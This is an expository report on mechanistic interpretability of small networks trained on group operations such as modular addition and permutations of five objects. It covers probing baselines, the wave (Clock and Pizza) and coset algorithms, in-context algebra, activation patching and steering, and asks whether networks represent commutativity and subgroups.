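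An untrained network is another common baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared a trained language model with 100 randomly reinitialised versions of it. Much of the information about parts of speech was already in the token embeddings and survived a pass through random layers. The paper therefore focuses on how far the trained model's result exceeds those of the random versions.

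This baseline can be too strict for group networks. The untrained layer described earlier adds together one random vector for each number. With only 100 such vectors in 1,000 dimensions, a linear probe can identify membership in any set perfectly, so training can't raise the probe's score and may lower it. Training can still create a gap between the probe's scores on subgroups and on random sets, so this gap is the better measure of what the network has learned.

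### Testing the probe on elements it has not seen

A tester can rule out memorising more directly by leaving some elements out of the *probe's* training. Neuroscientists call this cross-condition generalisation. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains it with coloured shapes. The experimenter trains a decoder to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes, then tests it on blue ones. If the decoder succeeds, the brain encodes shape in much the same way for both colours.

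Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used the test to define when a group of neurons represents a variable in an "abstract format". They trained monkeys on a task with two sets of rules, which alternated without warning every 50 to 70 trials. After a picture appeared, a linear decoder identified the rules in force with about 90% accuracy from neurons in one part of the prefrontal cortex. But a decoder trained on some combinations of picture and rules did no better than chance on others.

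Just before a picture appeared, cross-condition generalisation was lower in all three brain areas studied on trials that the monkeys went on to get wrong, while ordinary decoding showed no significant difference. Learning can also affect the two measures differently. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, ordinary decoding of shapes did not change as the animals learned, but decoding across different sets of stimuli improved.

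Bernardi and colleagues found the same contrast in an artificial network, which they trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as above 4 or not. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A linear decoder could read all 35 from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two divisions the network was trained on passed the cross-condition test. The other 33 also illustrate the gap between readable and used information, because the network's task required none of them.

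For $C_{100}$, the tester could train a probe on pairs drawn from 80 of the numbers and test it on pairs drawn from the other 20, ten even and ten odd. The network itself would have trained on all 100 numbers, so this test would avoid the problem in the tests with unseen elements, where training never adjusted some of the input weights. For a random set, the probe would score close to chance, because the labels of the first 80 numbers give almost no information about which of the other 20 are in the set.

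The table gives the balanced accuracy to expect from three simple kinds of internal state.

| What the state encodes | Both even | Both odd | Both in a random set | Both even, using numbers new to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers, as a sum of unrelated vectors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Only the parity of each number | 100% | 100% | About 53% | 100% |
| Only the answer, with unrelated vectors for different answers | 83% | 83% | About 54% | 83% |

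The first row describes the simple untrained layer. An ordinary probe reads parity from it perfectly but fails on new numbers, because even numbers have nothing in common in that layer. In the second row, all even numbers share a feature that the probe can recognise in numbers it hasn't seen. If a probe does better on subgroups than on random sets, that suggests the second row or, if the classes were balanced, the third. In every row, a pair of even numbers has the same score as a pair of odd numbers, so the coset control is still necessary even when a probe generalises to new elements.

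A different cross-condition test can separate the second and third rows. The tester trains a probe to classify the *first* number as even or odd, using only sums in which the second number is even, and then tests it on sums in which the second number is odd. If the state encodes each number's parity separately, the probe scores 100%. If the state encodes only the answer, the probe learns to classify the first number as even when the answer is even. That rule is always wrong when the second number is odd, so the probe scores 0%.

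### When a probe finds nothing

The transformers that learned $S_5$ quickly did so even though the probes found no sign of the alternating group. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a negative result shows only that a property isn't linearly decodable where the experimenter looked. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), for example, a linear probe predicted the final answers that the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave to multiple-choice questions with 32% accuracy, while a more flexible probe that used attention reached 88%. The flexible probe scored only 28% when trained on random labels, so it was probably decoding information from the model rather than working out the answers itself.

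The choice of label may also have hidden some structure in $S_5$. A network that predicts the right permutation has to distinguish even products from odd ones. Its states could encode the parity of the product perfectly, and a probe for the label "both even" could still be limited to 75% accuracy. The networks that learned quickly may have discarded the parities of the two inputs after combining them.

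Separate probes for the first element, the second element and the product would show whether this had happened. No linear probe on one-hot inputs can exceed 75% accuracy on the parity of the product, because that parity depends on whether the two input parities match. The product probe would therefore be especially informative in the network's middle layers, where a much higher score would show that the network had already combined the input parities.

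Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the slow learners may have reached cleaner solutions through grokking, which may capture more algebraic structure. This is possible, but the evidence is weak because they describe a trend without counting the networks on each side, and they don't report whether the slow learners memorised their training data first. The slow learners had also trained for longer by the time they converged, which gave weight decay more time to remove unnecessary detail from their internal states. To separate these explanations, a tester could train the quick learners for another 100 passes and probe them again. If the alternating group then became readable, the length of training would explain the difference better than the speed of learning.

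## What the networks' algorithms say about commutativity and subgroups

A probe can find parity in a network's internal states without showing whether or how the network uses it. Researchers who reverse-engineer a network start from its weights and try to work out, step by step, how it gets from two elements to an answer. They have produced nearly complete accounts of some small networks trained on group operations. The examples on a twelve-hour clock and the figures for $C_{100}$ below are direct calculations unless a source is named.

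### Adding with waves

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. Its embeddings turn each number $a$ into the heights of several waves, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the wave's frequency. For each frequency, the two heights are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and going from one number to the next moves the point by $k/113$ of a full turn. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using the identities

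$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, the output weights score each possible answer $c$ by a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies $w_k$. The waves all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel at other answers.

On a twelve-hour clock, with one wave that goes round once, each hour covers 30 degrees. To add nine and five, start with their angles. Nine is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and five is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give $\cos(w(a+b)) = 0.5$ and $\sin(w(a+b)) = 0.87$, the point at 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. Adding a second wave with $k = 5$ raises the score of answer 2 from 1 to 2, while the best wrong answers, 0 and 4, score 1.

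The trained network relies on five frequencies. It produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a sum of five waves explains 95% of their variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the test error fell slightly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures, so the method doesn't depend on one-hot inputs.

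### Where commutativity comes from in the formula

The score depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their sum, so swapping them doesn't change it. The sorting counter described earlier handled order in a separate step and could still add without that step. The wave algorithm has no separate step for commutativity that could be removed without affecting addition.

Swapping $a$ and $b$ in the identities leaves $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ unchanged, but it exchanges $\sin(wa)\cos(wb)$ with $\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$. The network therefore gives the same answer in both orders only if it weights those last two products equally. In the one-wave clock, deleting $\sin(wa)\cos(wb)$ changes the answer to 9 + 5 from 2 to 0 but leaves 5 + 9 at 2. Deleting $\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ instead gives 3 in both orders, so the clock can no longer add but is still commutative.

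Nanda and colleagues measured these weights and found that, for all five frequencies, the two products that trade places when the inputs are swapped had equal weights to the precision reported, such as 41.8 and 41.8. The weights of the other two products, which also have to match for exact addition, differed by up to 8%. At this level of detail, the network is closer to perfect commutativity than to perfect addition. However, the transformer's shared embeddings could explain this if the network makes little use of position.

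### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can add in a different way. They called the algorithm above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on circles, but it then takes the midpoint of the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates.

On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between nine (270 degrees) and five (150 degrees) lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, which runs from 30 to 210 degrees. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions closest to these lines look like slices of a pizza. The network finds the answer by working out which slice contains the midpoint. Its score for $c$ on one circle is

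$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their answers are 2 and 0. Networks compensate by combining several circles. In the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined, keeping only one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and keeping three gave 91.4%.

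Both formulas are symmetric in $a$ and $b$, but the algorithms lose the order of the numbers at different stages. Taking a midpoint discards the order immediately, as the sorting counter does. The Clock first forms products in which the two numbers play different roles, and loses the order only when it adds these products. The Pizza network's early loss of order came from its design rather than from training. Zhong and colleagues had fixed its attention to be constant, so it added the two embeddings whatever its weights were. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes deliberately building in an order-blind step, in the expectation that networks will then skip the long memorising phase.

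To distinguish the two algorithms, Zhong and colleagues measured how the score for an answer changes when the embedding of the first or second number moves slightly. The two effects had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in the Pizza network and 0.33 in the Clock network. The Clock's lower similarity doesn't make it less commutative, because its formula is just as symmetric as the Pizza's. For the sum 9 + 5, the measurement compares moving 9 with moving 5. A test of commutativity would compare moving 9 in 9 + 5 with moving 9 in 5 + 9, and these effects are identical under the Clock's formula.

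### When the two orders activate different neurons

The account changes for MLPs that have separate input weights for the two places. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe a typical first-layer neuron as adding together one wave for each number:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi f(a-s_A)}{n} + \cos\frac{2\pi f(b-s_B)}{n}$$

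Here $f$ is the neuron's frequency, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are shifts that can differ between the two places. The neuron is active only when the total is positive. When $f = 1$, it contributes most to answers close to $s_A + s_B$.

A neuron on the twelve-hour clock with $f = 1$, $s_A = 0$ and $s_B = 3$ has a total of 0.5 for 9 + 5 but −1.87 for 5 + 9, so it is active for only one of the two orders. A second neuron with the shifts exchanged would respond to 5 + 9 exactly as the first responds to 9 + 5, and would favour the same answers. A network can therefore be commutative even if none of its neurons is. Such a network would process the two orders largely through different neurons, much as the plain counter handles them separately.

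If the two shifts are unrelated across neurons, then in the similarity test the first-layer states for 37 + 85 and 85 + 37 should on average be no more alike than those for different sums with the same answer. In either comparison, one number goes up and the other down by the same amount, and the expected similarity depends only on that amount. A clear gap between the two similarities in an MLP's first layer would therefore show that training had linked the two sets of input weights.

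### Matrices in place of waves

Waves suit cyclic groups, but permutations need something more general. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use matrix representations. A matrix is a square grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another, and two matrices can be multiplied to give a third. A matrix representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$, then

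$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b) = \rho(a*b)$$

In this phrase, "representation" is a mathematical term and doesn't imply that one thing stands for another. A cyclic group can be represented by matrices that rotate a plane. The entries of these matrices are the cosines and sines of the wave algorithm, and each frequency gives a different set of rotations. Irreducible representations, the basic patterns mentioned earlier, are those that don't break down into smaller ones.

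According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ for its two inputs, multiplies them to get $\rho(a*b)$, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace of $\rho(a*b)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest here when this product is the identity matrix. The last step can therefore be described as checking whether $a*b*c^{-1}$ is the identity element. On this account, every problem involves the identity, which would explain why accuracy was no higher on problems that contain it.

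In the main network trained on $S_5$, two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores for all products. One represents each permutation as a 4 × 4 matrix, and the other, called the sign, assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The input embeddings spanned only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, which matches the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix plus the sign.

Commutativity then depends on which matrices a network has learned. Rotations of a plane give the same result in either order, but most pairs of the 4 × 4 matrices for $S_5$ don't. Compared with a network trained on $S_5$, one trained on $C_{100}$ would not need an extra component for commutativity.

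The sign appeared in the scores after about 250 passes through the training data, while the 4 × 4 matrices took about 50,000. Between those points, the network should have predicted an answer's parity much more accurately than the exact answer. Predicting the parity correctly reduces the possible answers from 120 to 60 for every product, whether or not its elements are in the alternating group. This may help to explain why Kvinge and colleagues found no early advantage on problems within a subgroup. The analysis of wrong answers suggested earlier could detect whether the network had learned parity.

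### How the sign separates the alternating group

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks of the same design and reached a different conclusion. The neurons seemed to sort permutations into cosets. Apart from the sign, the researchers found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices.

The simplest case uses the signs of the two inputs, $s_1$ and $s_2$. One neuron computes $s_1 - s_2$ and replaces negative results with zero, and a partner neuron does the same with $s_2 - s_1$.

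| First input | Second input | First neuron | Partner neuron | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 2 | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | 0 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 | Even |

The two neurons add up to 2 when the product is odd and 0 when it is even, so the output weights can favour the correct half of the group. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons for the sign.

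These neurons also show how a probe could miss the alternating group. They take the same values for a pair of even permutations as for a pair of odd ones, so a probe on them could detect the parity of the product but not the label that Kvinge and colleagues used.

The sign alone can't identify a product, so the networks use other subgroups too. The 24 permutations of five objects that leave a particular object in place form a subgroup, and its cosets sort permutations by what happens to that object. Pairs of these subgroups let a neuron test whether the product puts a given object in a given place. Tests for all 25 combinations of object and place are together enough to identify any permutation in $S_5$. Most of these neurons rule out a placement by becoming active when the object is not in that place.

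Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$. For over 99% of the neurons, the responses to each input varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group. Most of these neurons were almost perfectly constant on each coset, a closer fit than the weak matches that a search through all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ might be expected to find by chance. Removing the neurons that didn't fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks.

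### How the accounts fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, found that both teams had described real features of the same neurons. The 4 × 4 matrices act on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, which every matrix only rearranges. A neuron's response to one input measures how far the image of one of these vectors extends along a fixed direction. The response is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, but it depends only on which of the five vectors is the image, so it is the same for every permutation in a coset, as Stander and colleagues observed.

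Wu and colleagues tested explanations by using them to prove that a network is accurate. A good explanation should allow a proof that is faster than running every input and still guarantees an accuracy close to the true one. Proofs based on their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on $S_5$, in about 30% of the time needed to run every input. Proofs based on the coset account alone guaranteed nothing for any network. That doesn't refute the account, since the proofs had to assume the worst about everything it left unspecified. The new explanation gave no useful guarantee for about half the networks, many of which visibly departed from the proposed pattern.

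In the networks that fit the explanation, the score for a candidate $z$ as the product of $x$ and $y$ depends only on $x^{-1} * z * y^{-1}$. In $C_{100}$, with inputs $a$ and $b$ and candidate $c$, this expression becomes $c - a - b$. Swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change it, so a network with this property would give identical scores to $a + b$ and $b + a$. The property describes how the scores shift when either input changes, without reference to commutativity, which follows only when the group is commutative.

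McCracken and colleagues offer a broader reconciliation that also covers the Clock and the Pizza. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation modulo 100 into one modulo 4 and one modulo 25. The sum 37 + 85 has remainders 2 and 22, and 22 is the only number from 0 to 99 with both. Each remainder identifies a coset, and the answer is the number that belongs to both cosets.

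This can't work exactly in a group of prime size, such as $C_{67}$, because it has no useful subgroups. McCracken and colleagues therefore define *approximate* cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Each neuron narrows the answer down to such a set, and several frequencies together identify the answer. They found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the group's size, and that whether the size is prime makes little difference. So networks trained on cyclic groups don't seem to depend on genuine subgroups.

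This may help to explain why the probes gave such variable results. In $C_{100}$, there are 50 distinct frequencies. A linear classifier can separate even from odd numbers perfectly using wave embeddings only if $k = 50$ is among them, because that wave alternates between 1 and −1. For the multiples of 5, it can use $k = 20$ or $k = 40$. If a network chose five frequencies at random, it would include the one for parity 10% of the time and at least one of those for multiples of 5 about 19% of the time. (Later layers could also produce the parity wave from $k = 25$.)

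Architecture should matter too. McCracken and colleagues report that MLPs with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer use all the frequencies, while those with more layers or trainable embeddings use far fewer. The MLPs whose results Kvinge and colleagues plotted had two hidden layers, and their transformers had trainable embeddings. Listing the frequencies in each network would show whether the probes succeeded in the networks that contained the relevant wave.

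### Theory and experiments from 2026

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* gives a mathematical reason to expect such structure. It proves that, in an idealised form of training, each neuron of a two-layer network almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if the representation is complex. For commutative groups, the neurons spread evenly over the available representations. Parity is one of the representations of $C_{100}$, so a network with 1,000 neurons trained on that group should have roughly ten or twenty that specialise in parity. The proof assumes that neurons square their inputs. It also assumes that the network trains on the whole operation table, so it doesn't explain how a network generalises to products it hasn't seen.

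The unreviewed forum project described earlier was meant to test directly whether networks use matrices or cosets. Its two groups, each with 104 elements, have representations with the same traces, so traces couldn't explain any difference between the trained networks. Full matrices explained more of the scores than traces alone, by an average of 6.3 percentage points for one group and 3.8 for the other, but the difference between the groups was the opposite of what the author predicted. The gain also doesn't show that the networks multiply matrices, because any network that generalises on these groups needs more information than the traces contain.

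*From Symmetry to Invariance* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) keeps the operation the same and changes the notation. It uses a finite field with eight elements, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Each element can be written as three binary digits, and the digits can be assigned in 168 ways. These notations form 56 sets of three, and those within a set share a multiplication table. Zhang and Zhang trained models on two notations from each set and tested them on the third.

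In their main method, a model learns the transformation that turns one notation into the next in its set. Applying it repeatedly recovers the whole set, and a fixed rule then picks one standard notation. Multiplication in the unseen notations was nearly perfect when the standard notation matched exactly. The experimenters made the symmetry the model's training target and supplied the rule for using it, so the result doesn't show whether networks discover such symmetries as a by-product of learning an operation, which is what Kvinge and colleagues wanted to know.

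### Represented or only respected

Parity is a good candidate for a property that the $S_5$ networks represent. The embeddings carry information about it, and the sign neurons use that information to choose between odd and even answers. If a network misclassified an even permutation as odd, it would favour answers of the wrong parity, and we would have to mention parity to explain the error.

It is less clear that the network represents the even permutations *as a subgroup*. The sign neurons treat the two cosets symmetrically, since reversing every sign would only swap the two neurons. The difference between the cosets appears at the output, where two inputs of the same parity raise the scores of even answers. This step relies on the even permutations being closed under multiplication, which the odd ones are not. The mechanism therefore depends on the property that makes the even coset a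 subgroup, although no state in the network represents that property.

The case for commutativity is weaker. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the wave algorithm as representing numbers as rotations and then composing them. Rotations of a plane give the same result in either order, but the algorithm doesn't use this fact to simplify or check anything. Of the three claims distinguished earlier, the one about outputs is certainly true of a network that adds with waves. A single mechanism handles both orders in the Pizza algorithm, but an MLP with unrelated shifts may send the two orders through different neurons.

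Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat compact algorithms of this kind as a form of understanding. A good argument for this view is that the network that adds modulo 113 has replaced 12,769 facts with one procedure, which also gives the right answer for sums that were not in the training data. If understanding means grasping how facts are connected, the network has something that the printed table lacks.

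But understanding addition in this sense doesn't have to include understanding commutativity. The plain counter is also compact, although it handles the two orders separately. The wave algorithm also doesn't enable a network to apply commutativity to new problems, such as rearranging a long sum.

A sceptic could go further and argue that these concepts exist only in the researchers' descriptions. The network multiplies and adds numbers, and the researchers call the results waves, matrices or cosets. Three teams described the same kind of $S_5$ network in three ways. *The Discrete-Log Clock* gives another example, from networks that multiply modulo a prime. These had seemed to use almost every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. The same weights showed a simple pattern when the analysis listed the non-zero numbers as powers of one number, because multiplying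 powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5.

However, researchers can't impose whatever description they like. Reordering the numbers would not turn a large set of random embeddings into a few waves, so finding an order that works reveals something about the network. The proofs by Wu and colleagues also failed on many networks whose weights didn't match the explanation. The sceptic is therefore probably wrong about waves and cosets, but has a stronger case about commutativity, because we could predict every score of the wave algorithm without using that word, whereas we need parity to explain what the sign neurons in an $S_5$ network do.

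## Interventions on internal states

To test whether a network uses an internal state, a researcher can change that state during a run and check whether the network's answer changes. Kvinge and colleagues did not do this, but other researchers have done it in networks that learn group operations in a different way. The worked examples, counts of commuting pairs and proposed experiments below are this report's own unless a source is named.

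### Activation patching and the indirect effect

Activation patching copies part of an internal state from one run of a network into another. Suppose a transformer trained on $C_{100}$ answers 37 + 85 with 22 and 12 + 40 with 52. The tester runs 37 + 85 and saves the output of one attention head (one of several that run in parallel in each attention step). The tester then runs 12 + 40, but replaces that head's output with the saved one. If the answer changes from 52 to 22, the head's output was enough to determine the answer.

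The indirect effect measures the size of such a change. Let $s$ be the input that supplies the saved output $h(s)$, $s'$ the input that receives it, and $t$ the answer the tester expects the patch to produce. Then

$$\text{IE} = P(t \mid s',\, h \leftarrow h(s)) - P(t \mid s')$$

The first term is the probability of $t$ with the patch, and the second is the probability without it. An indirect effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the probability of $t$, and an effect of 1 means that the patch raised it from 0 to 1. Researchers usually report the average over many pairs of inputs.

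Patching can miss a component that the network uses, because parts that normally do little can take over when a tester disables another part (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). A small effect is therefore weaker evidence that a component is unused than a large effect is that it is used.

### Symbols without fixed meanings

In the networks discussed so far, training can store facts about 37 in the embedding for 37, because the symbol always means the same thing. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed this possibility in *In-Context Algebra*. They trained transformers on sequences of products such as $ab = c$, written with 16 letters, and randomly reassigned the letters to group elements for every sequence. The letter $b$ might be the identity in one sequence and a flip in the next, so the network must infer each letter's meaning from the other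 products in the sequence.

The main model had four layers, with eight attention heads per layer and an internal state of 1,024 numbers at each position. Each training sequence contained 200 products, or facts, from one or more of 11 groups with at most ten elements: the cyclic groups $C_3$ to $C_{10}$ and the dihedral groups $D_3$, $D_4$ and $D_5$. When a sequence included several groups, each group had its own letters.

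In sequences this long, the network could answer about 90% of questions by copying an earlier answer. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested it on questions whose product didn't appear in the sequence in either order. With enough facts, it was still almost always right, even for groups of eight elements that were absent from its training.

To find out how the network did this, they built five kinds of test sequence, each containing the facts needed for a particular method.

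| Method | How it answers $ab$ | Accuracy with 50 facts | Accuracy with 100 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | Copies the answer from an earlier $ab = c$ | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | Copies the answer from $ba = c$ | 98% | 99% |
| Identity | Sees from $db = d$ that $b$ is the identity, and answers $a$ | 99% | 100% |
| Cancellation | Rules out the answers to other products that start with $a$ or end with $b$ | 97% | 92% |
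| Associativity | Combines facts such as $cd = b$, $ac = e$ and $ed = f$ to get $f$ | 60.2% | 56.5% |

Cancellation accuracy depended heavily on sequence length, rising from 57% after five facts to 76% after 200. The associativity scores are well above the 10 to 33% expected from random guessing among a group's elements, but they suggest that the network learned this method only partially.

A high score doesn't prove that the network used the intended method, because several methods may work on the same sequence. For example, a network that sees $ba = c$ might still find the answer to $ab$ by elimination. Todd and colleagues used interventions to distinguish between these methods.

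### One head for both kinds of copying

They first patched the output of each attention head from sequences that allowed verbatim copying into sequences that allowed no copying. One head in the last layer had an average indirect effect of 0.91, so patching it raised the probability of the target answer by 91 percentage points on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. That head was also the only one with a large effect for commutative copying, at 0.48.

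They then looked at which positions the head attended to and which letters its output made more likely. If the question is $kc$ and the sequence contains $kc = f$, the head attends to $f$ in that fact and raises its score. If the sequence contains only the reversed fact $ck = f$, the head uses that one. When both are present, it attends to the exact match.

This head is a common cause of the kind Evans and Davies described, since it can supply the answer to $kc$ from a fact in either order. This evidence is better than a gap in symmetric consistency because the experimenters changed the head's output and the answers changed.

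### Whether the copying head represents commutativity

The head copies the reversed answer even when order matters. In cyclic groups, when the sequence contained only the reversed fact, the letter whose score the head raised most was correct 97% of the time. In dihedral groups, that letter was correct only 32.5% of the time, but it was the letter the head attended to most 97% of the time. Among pairs of different elements, 40% commute in $D_3$, 57% in $D_4$ and 33% in $D_5$. The head's success rate in dihedral groups is therefore close to what we would expect if it copied the reversed answer regardless of whether the elements commute.

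The 32.5% measures the head's contribution, not the network's final answer. Seven other heads in the same layer add their outputs to the running sum, and an MLP follows, so the rest of the network can outweigh the head's mistake. This probably happens often if the commutative copying test, on which the network scored 98 to 99%, included pairs that don't commute.

Eight of the 11 training groups in this experiment are commutative and three are not, so an internal state could represent whether a group is commutative. Commutativity doesn't vary when a network is trained only on $C_{100}$. If all 11 groups were equally common, learning whether a group is commutative would provide 0.85 bits of information.

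One interpretation is that the head misrepresents dihedral groups as commutative. The appeal to function gives this some support, since on Millikan and Dretske's view something can have a function and fail to perform it. If the training groups were equally common, the reversed answer would be correct for about 85% of pairs of different elements, which would explain why training produced a head that copies it.

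But supplying an answer is a different function from indicating whether a group is commutative. Harding's criteria also require the head to carry information about which kind of group it is dealing with, and a head that copies the reversed answer in both kinds gives no sign of doing so. It makes more sense to say that the head misrepresents the *product*. Its output usually carries information about the correct product, and the network uses that information, but in dihedral groups the output is often wrong.

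Another interpretation, that the head tends to ignore order, is closer but not quite right, because the head selects an exact match over a reversed one. It uses the reversed fact only when there is no better match, which is reasonable if the answer is usually right.

The head can give the same answer for both orders without representing commutativity. Its errors in dihedral groups are especially clear evidence that it links the two orders, because the shared answer there can't come from computing both products correctly. But nothing found in the head represents the fact that order doesn't matter in a particular group. The evidence therefore supports a shared mechanism without a representation of commutativity in this head, though another part of the network might still track the property.

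To test whether a network represents commutativity, a tester could look for a state that differs between commutative and non-commutative sequences and controls whether the network copies reversed answers. The sequences should contain $ba$ but not $ab$, and the tester should compare groups of equal size ($C_6$ with $D_3$, $C_8$ with $D_4$, and $C_{10}$ with $D_5$) so that size can't explain the difference. The state should also distinguish commutative from non-commutative groups that are new to the network, such as the three eight-element groups that Todd and colleagues left out of training, two of which are commutative. The tester would then patch the state between commutative and non-commutative sequences to see whether the copying changes.

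| Interpretation | Does such a state exist? | Expected effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| A habit, with no representation of commutativity | No, or the network doesn't use it | The network continues to copy reversed answers |
| A correct representation of commutativity | Yes | Copying of reversed answers starts or stops |
| Occasional misrepresentation | Yes, but it is sometimes wrong | Correcting the state prevents the wrong copies |

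Verbatim copying should continue throughout, since otherwise the patch might have disabled the head. The tester should also include pairs of rotations in $D_5$, which commute although the group as a whole doesn't. They would show whether the state tracks commutativity of the group or of the particular pair.

### Steering identity behaviour

Networks with fixed symbols failed their test for the identity, possibly because they had no way to pass it. The networks in *In-Context Algebra* can learn from the sequence which letter is the identity. Todd and colleagues found a direction in the output of these networks' last attention layer that separates questions containing the identity from other questions.

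This direction was tested by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the internal state during a run. When steered towards the identity side on 5,000 questions that didn't contain the identity, the network answered with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time, though it gave the two letters nearly equal scores.

The network normally chooses between the letters through a second process, in which the copying head described above also lowers the score of whichever letter earlier facts imply is the identity. When the experimenters combined steering with a false fact implying that the first letter was the identity, the network answered with the second letter 96.1% of the time. When the false fact implied that the second letter was the identity, the network answered with the first letter 79.6% of the time.

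The false facts could also lead the network to a wrong answer without any steering. In those cases, steering it away from the identity side restored the correct answer 97.0% of the time. This comes close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, because correcting the state also corrected the answer.

The direction could represent "this question contains the identity" or "the answer is one of the two letters in the question", since in a group both are true of exactly the same questions. The second description fits the effect of steering better, because steering raises both letters' scores.

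A different operation could separate the presence of the identity from an answer that repeats one of the inputs. If the operation takes the larger of two numbers from 0 to 5, the identity is 0, but the answer is always one of the inputs. The tester could check which side of the direction the state for 3 and 2 falls on, since the answer is 3 but neither input is 0. This operation is associative but doesn't form a group, and the network also did well on another operation like that.

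### A subspace for group membership

Cancellation requires the network to keep track of which letters belong to the same group and which answers other products rule out. Suppose a group consists of the letters $p$, $e$, $f$, $a$ and $n$, and the sequence contains $pf = p$, $pp = e$, $pn = f$ and $ee = n$. The answer to $pe$ can't be $p$, $e$ or $f$, because other products starting with $p$ have those answers. It can't be $n$ either, because $ee$ also ends with $e$ and its answer is $n$, so it must be $a$.

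Todd and colleagues tested whether the network stores the group's members separately from the ruled-out answers. They looked for a subspace, a set of directions within the internal state, that encodes only the members. Let $h(s)$ and $h(s')$ be the last attention layer's outputs for two sequences, and let $W$ be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector in the subspace. The experimenters ran $s'$ with the combined state

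$$W h(s) + (I - W)h(s')$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. If the subspace encodes membership, the network should take the members from $s$, remove the answers ruled out in $s'$, and give the letter that remains. After the experimenters had trained a 16-dimensional subspace on 2,000 pairs of sequences to produce this result, the network gave the predicted answer in 99.8% of tests.

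The experimenters trained the subspace to pass this test, so the score alone might reflect the training procedure. But the same procedure failed at most other places in the network. Probes on the subspace also identified whether a given letter was a member with 91 to 96% accuracy. The procedure doesn't succeed with every hypothesis either. A separate subspace for ruled-out answers reached only about 75% until the experimenters excluded questions involving the identity, which the network seems to solve in another way.

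The subspace might track which letters have appeared together instead of which belong to the same group. If a sequence contains $pf = p$ and $fa = a$, then $p$ and $a$ must belong to the same group, even if they never appear in the same product. In long sequences, most members of a group will have appeared together, so short sequences would be a better test. The result also concerns whole groups, so it doesn't show that the network separates a subgroup, such as the turns in $D_5$, from the rest of its group.

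### Causal abstraction

The membership test compares the network's answer after a patch with the answer a hypothetical algorithm would give after the same change. Causal abstraction generalises this comparison. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use the theory to describe patching, steering and several other methods in the same terms.

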